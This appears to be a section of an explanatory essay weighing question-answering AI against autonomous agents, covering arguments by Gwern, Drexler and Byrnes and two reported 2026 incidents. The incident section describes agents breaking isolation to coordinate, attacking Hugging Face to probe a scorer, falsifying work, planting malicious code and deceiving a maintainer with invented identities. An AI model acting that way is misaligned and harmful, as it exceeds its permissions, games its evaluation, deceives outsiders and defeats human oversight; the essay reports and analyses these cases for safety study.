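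The claim that answering systems are unsafe and the claim that people will build agents anyway need different evidence and have different consequences. Hidden goals and misleading plans are reasons to doubt that an answering system is safe, but they aren't evidence about what companies will buy. If answering systems can be safe but people build agents anyway, a safe answering system is still useful as an adviser or guardrail, although it won't prevent a conflict with somebody else's agent. Even a perfectly enforced ban on agents would leave a serious danger if answering systems can't be made safe.

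Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic argument and an argument about intelligence. The economic argument is that people are slow. Suppose a system takes one minute to produce an answer and a person takes nine minutes to check it and act on it. Making the system ten times faster only shortens the whole process from 10 minutes to 9.1. Removing the person from the original process would make it ten times faster, and removing the person after the upgrade would make it 91 times faster. So the faster the AI gets, the more its owner gains by not waiting for anyone. The general rule, known in computer science as Amdahl's law, is that speeding up one step helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time.

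Gwern's examples include high-frequency trading, where firms can't have many people approving trades, and military drones, where operational pressure may be leading human controllers to approve decisions without really reviewing them. In "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the players mainly picked among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, human errors were increasingly deciding games, including errors as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

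Chess is a favourable case for removing people, because a program's worst mistake only loses one game. Where a mistake could be irreparable, even a slow and fallible check may be worth having. People can also approve some steps and not others. Suppose a task has 200 steps of six seconds each, and a person needs two minutes to approve a step. Approving every step makes the task take seven hours instead of 20 minutes. If the person approves only the ten steps that spend money or contact strangers, it takes 40 minutes. This weakens the economic argument against human oversight, but it doesn't strengthen the case for a pure answering system, since a program would still carry out the other 190 steps.

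Genewein and colleagues also expect economic pressure to reduce human oversight, because human feedback is slow and expensive both in training and in use. They add that an agent that is corrected less has to rely more on its internal objectives, which increases the risk that it pursues instrumental goals in ways nobody intended. They accept that a superhuman system need not be an agent, but they think the most influential systems will probably be autonomous. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the simpler explanation that companies make their AI systems into agents because it makes business sense and users want it. *Tools want to become agents* also describes how a tool's plans tend to use the tool itself, which could add to this pressure.

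### Whether agents are also more intelligent

Gwern also argues that agents will be better even at answering questions, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose one of the 1,024 sections of a pipeline is leaking, and a test at any joint shows which side the leak is on. Someone who has to choose all the tests in advance must test all 1,023 joints to be sure of finding the leak, but someone who sees each result before choosing the next test can start in the middle, halve the possibilities each time and find it in ten.

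Gwern also gives a proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it is a tool. It therefore does at least as well when actions are useless and can do better when they help. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is pointless. Learning that may take a lot of training, so the proof doesn't show that an agent would do better than a tool given the same amount of training. In practice, language models gained much of their knowledge by predicting existing text, and developers added rewards and tools afterwards.

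Many of Gwern's examples also involve a much weaker kind of agency than the argument for conflict requires, such as a network choosing which parts of an image to examine closely or how long to compute before answering. A predictor could do both without access to anything outside its own computer and without having preferences about what happens there. These examples suggest that a useful answering system needs to make some internal choices, but they are not a reason to give it outside access, such as an email account.

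The pipeline example does involve the outside world, but an oracle could tell an engineer which joint to test next. It would still need only ten tests, though it would have to wait for the engineer each time. In cases like this, the argument about intelligence therefore reduces to the economic one.

### Services, barriers and bright lines

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that people could get most of the benefits of automation without a single general agent. He proposed that superhuman abilities could come from many AI services, each of which does a bounded task with limited resources and then stops. One service could find plumbers for the museum, another could compare their quotes, and a third could check outgoing messages for false claims. Other services would improve AI, some by proposing designs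 and others by testing them, so rapid progress would not require an AI that rewrites itself.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks automation needs one system with an open-ended goal. A service that compares quotes doesn't need the manager's cancellation rights. But something still has to connect the services, and if a program does this by repeatedly requesting the most helpful next step and calling the right service, it recreates the museum's loop with more parts. Drexler argued that highly capable AI does not require agents, not that nobody would build them. He also argued that people facing a dangerous agent could already have powerful services to help them deal with it.

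Byrnes replies to Gwern that every safer design faces the same problem. An agent that avoids large side effects will achieve less than one that doesn't, and an agent that asks permission will be slower. There will always be a more powerful and less safe alternative, so at some point people have to agree not to build it. Byrnes thinks oracles would be a good place to stop, because they could provide most of the benefits, including help with designing better oracles or a safe agent.

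He gives two reasons why an agreement to stop at oracles might be easier to keep. Turning an oracle into an unrestricted agent should take more technical work than removing the restrictions from a cautious agent, which a single rogue employee might manage. The rule would also be simple enough for outsiders to verify: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.) An agreement to build only agents with acceptably small side effects would instead lead to endless disputes about what counts as acceptable.

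The technical barrier now looks low. Byrnes guessed that it was probably not that high, and if a language model already knows how to plan, the museum's five steps are most of what it takes to turn it into an agent. The argument for a simple rule is stronger, because an inspector can check what a computer is connected to much more easily than what goals a network has. But a company could obey the rule by hiring people to copy each answer from the screen into another computer. A reply to Byrnes's post makes the related point that keeping people formally in the loop may make little practical difference. The replies also warn that a government with a competitive advantage at stake would insist that its own system was still too narrow for the rule to apply. Byrnes assumed throughout that the problem of making oracles honest had already been solved. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post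 contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

If agents are coming anyway, answering systems that are harmless on their own might still do damage by giving future agents better planning abilities. *LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests that it might therefore be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on language models that plan, so that agents arrive while they are still weak. This is a gamble, because it would bring forward the more dangerous kind of system on the assumption that nothing can prevent it. It may also be too late to try, since companies now sell capable planners and agents together.

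### What acting added in 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 show what current models can do when a scaffold lets them act. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents could run code and install software packages, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

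Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that the test's designers had accidentally made impossible to complete as intended. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents divided the work among themselves, and one gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had falsified passages, always on a small scale.

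Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. This could suggest a goal beyond each agent's own score. But some of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have felt they had little to lose. METR's investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to analyse over a thousand long transcripts, so the smaller details are uncertain.

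The other incident took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

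In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent malicious files to real people and left behind accounts that later agents used. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and no agent broke out of its test environment, as Scientific American also reported.

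Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). That is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort and later agents built on what earlier ones had left. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, but in others it broke the rules even though it had everything it needed. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to, and AISI can't be sure when they understood that the people they were contacting were real.

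In both incidents the agents were trying to complete a task that people had set, so neither is good evidence that a model had a lasting goal of its own. They do show that a scaffold and a difficult task can be enough to produce deception and attacks on outsiders. Without tools, the same models could have done only some of this:

| What the agents did | What they needed besides text | What the same model could do by only answering questions |
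|---|---|---|
| Attacked Hugging Face | The ability to run code and reach other computers | Advise a person who wanted to carry out an attack |
| Coordinated in large numbers | A channel between agents | Nothing, unless people or programs pass its answers to other copies |
| Submitted malicious code to a public project | An account on the site that hosts it | Put malicious code in an answer to a programmer |
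| Pressed the maintainer to approve the code | Several accounts under false names | Persuade the person asking, or write messages for a user who wants to deceive somebody else |
| Left accounts for later agents | Storage that outlasts a run | Nothing, unless somebody saves its answers and shows them to later copies |

The malicious code is the most worrying item for an answering system, because programmers regularly ask language models for code and often run it, perhaps with less suspicion than the maintainer felt towards a stranger. This gives a model many opportunities to plant malicious code without internet access. But the agents in the AISI test did it because it seemed to help with their task. A request for a function to sort a list gives a model no such reason, so a model that sabotaged that answer would need a hidden goal, instructions from an attacker, or training that had taught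 it to write insecure code.

For the other items, the most important factor was that the agents could act without anyone's agreement. An answering system given the same impossible task might well have suggested deceiving a maintainer, but the person who set the task would have seen the suggestion. In the AISI test, the decision fell to a maintainer who had not agreed to take part. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.
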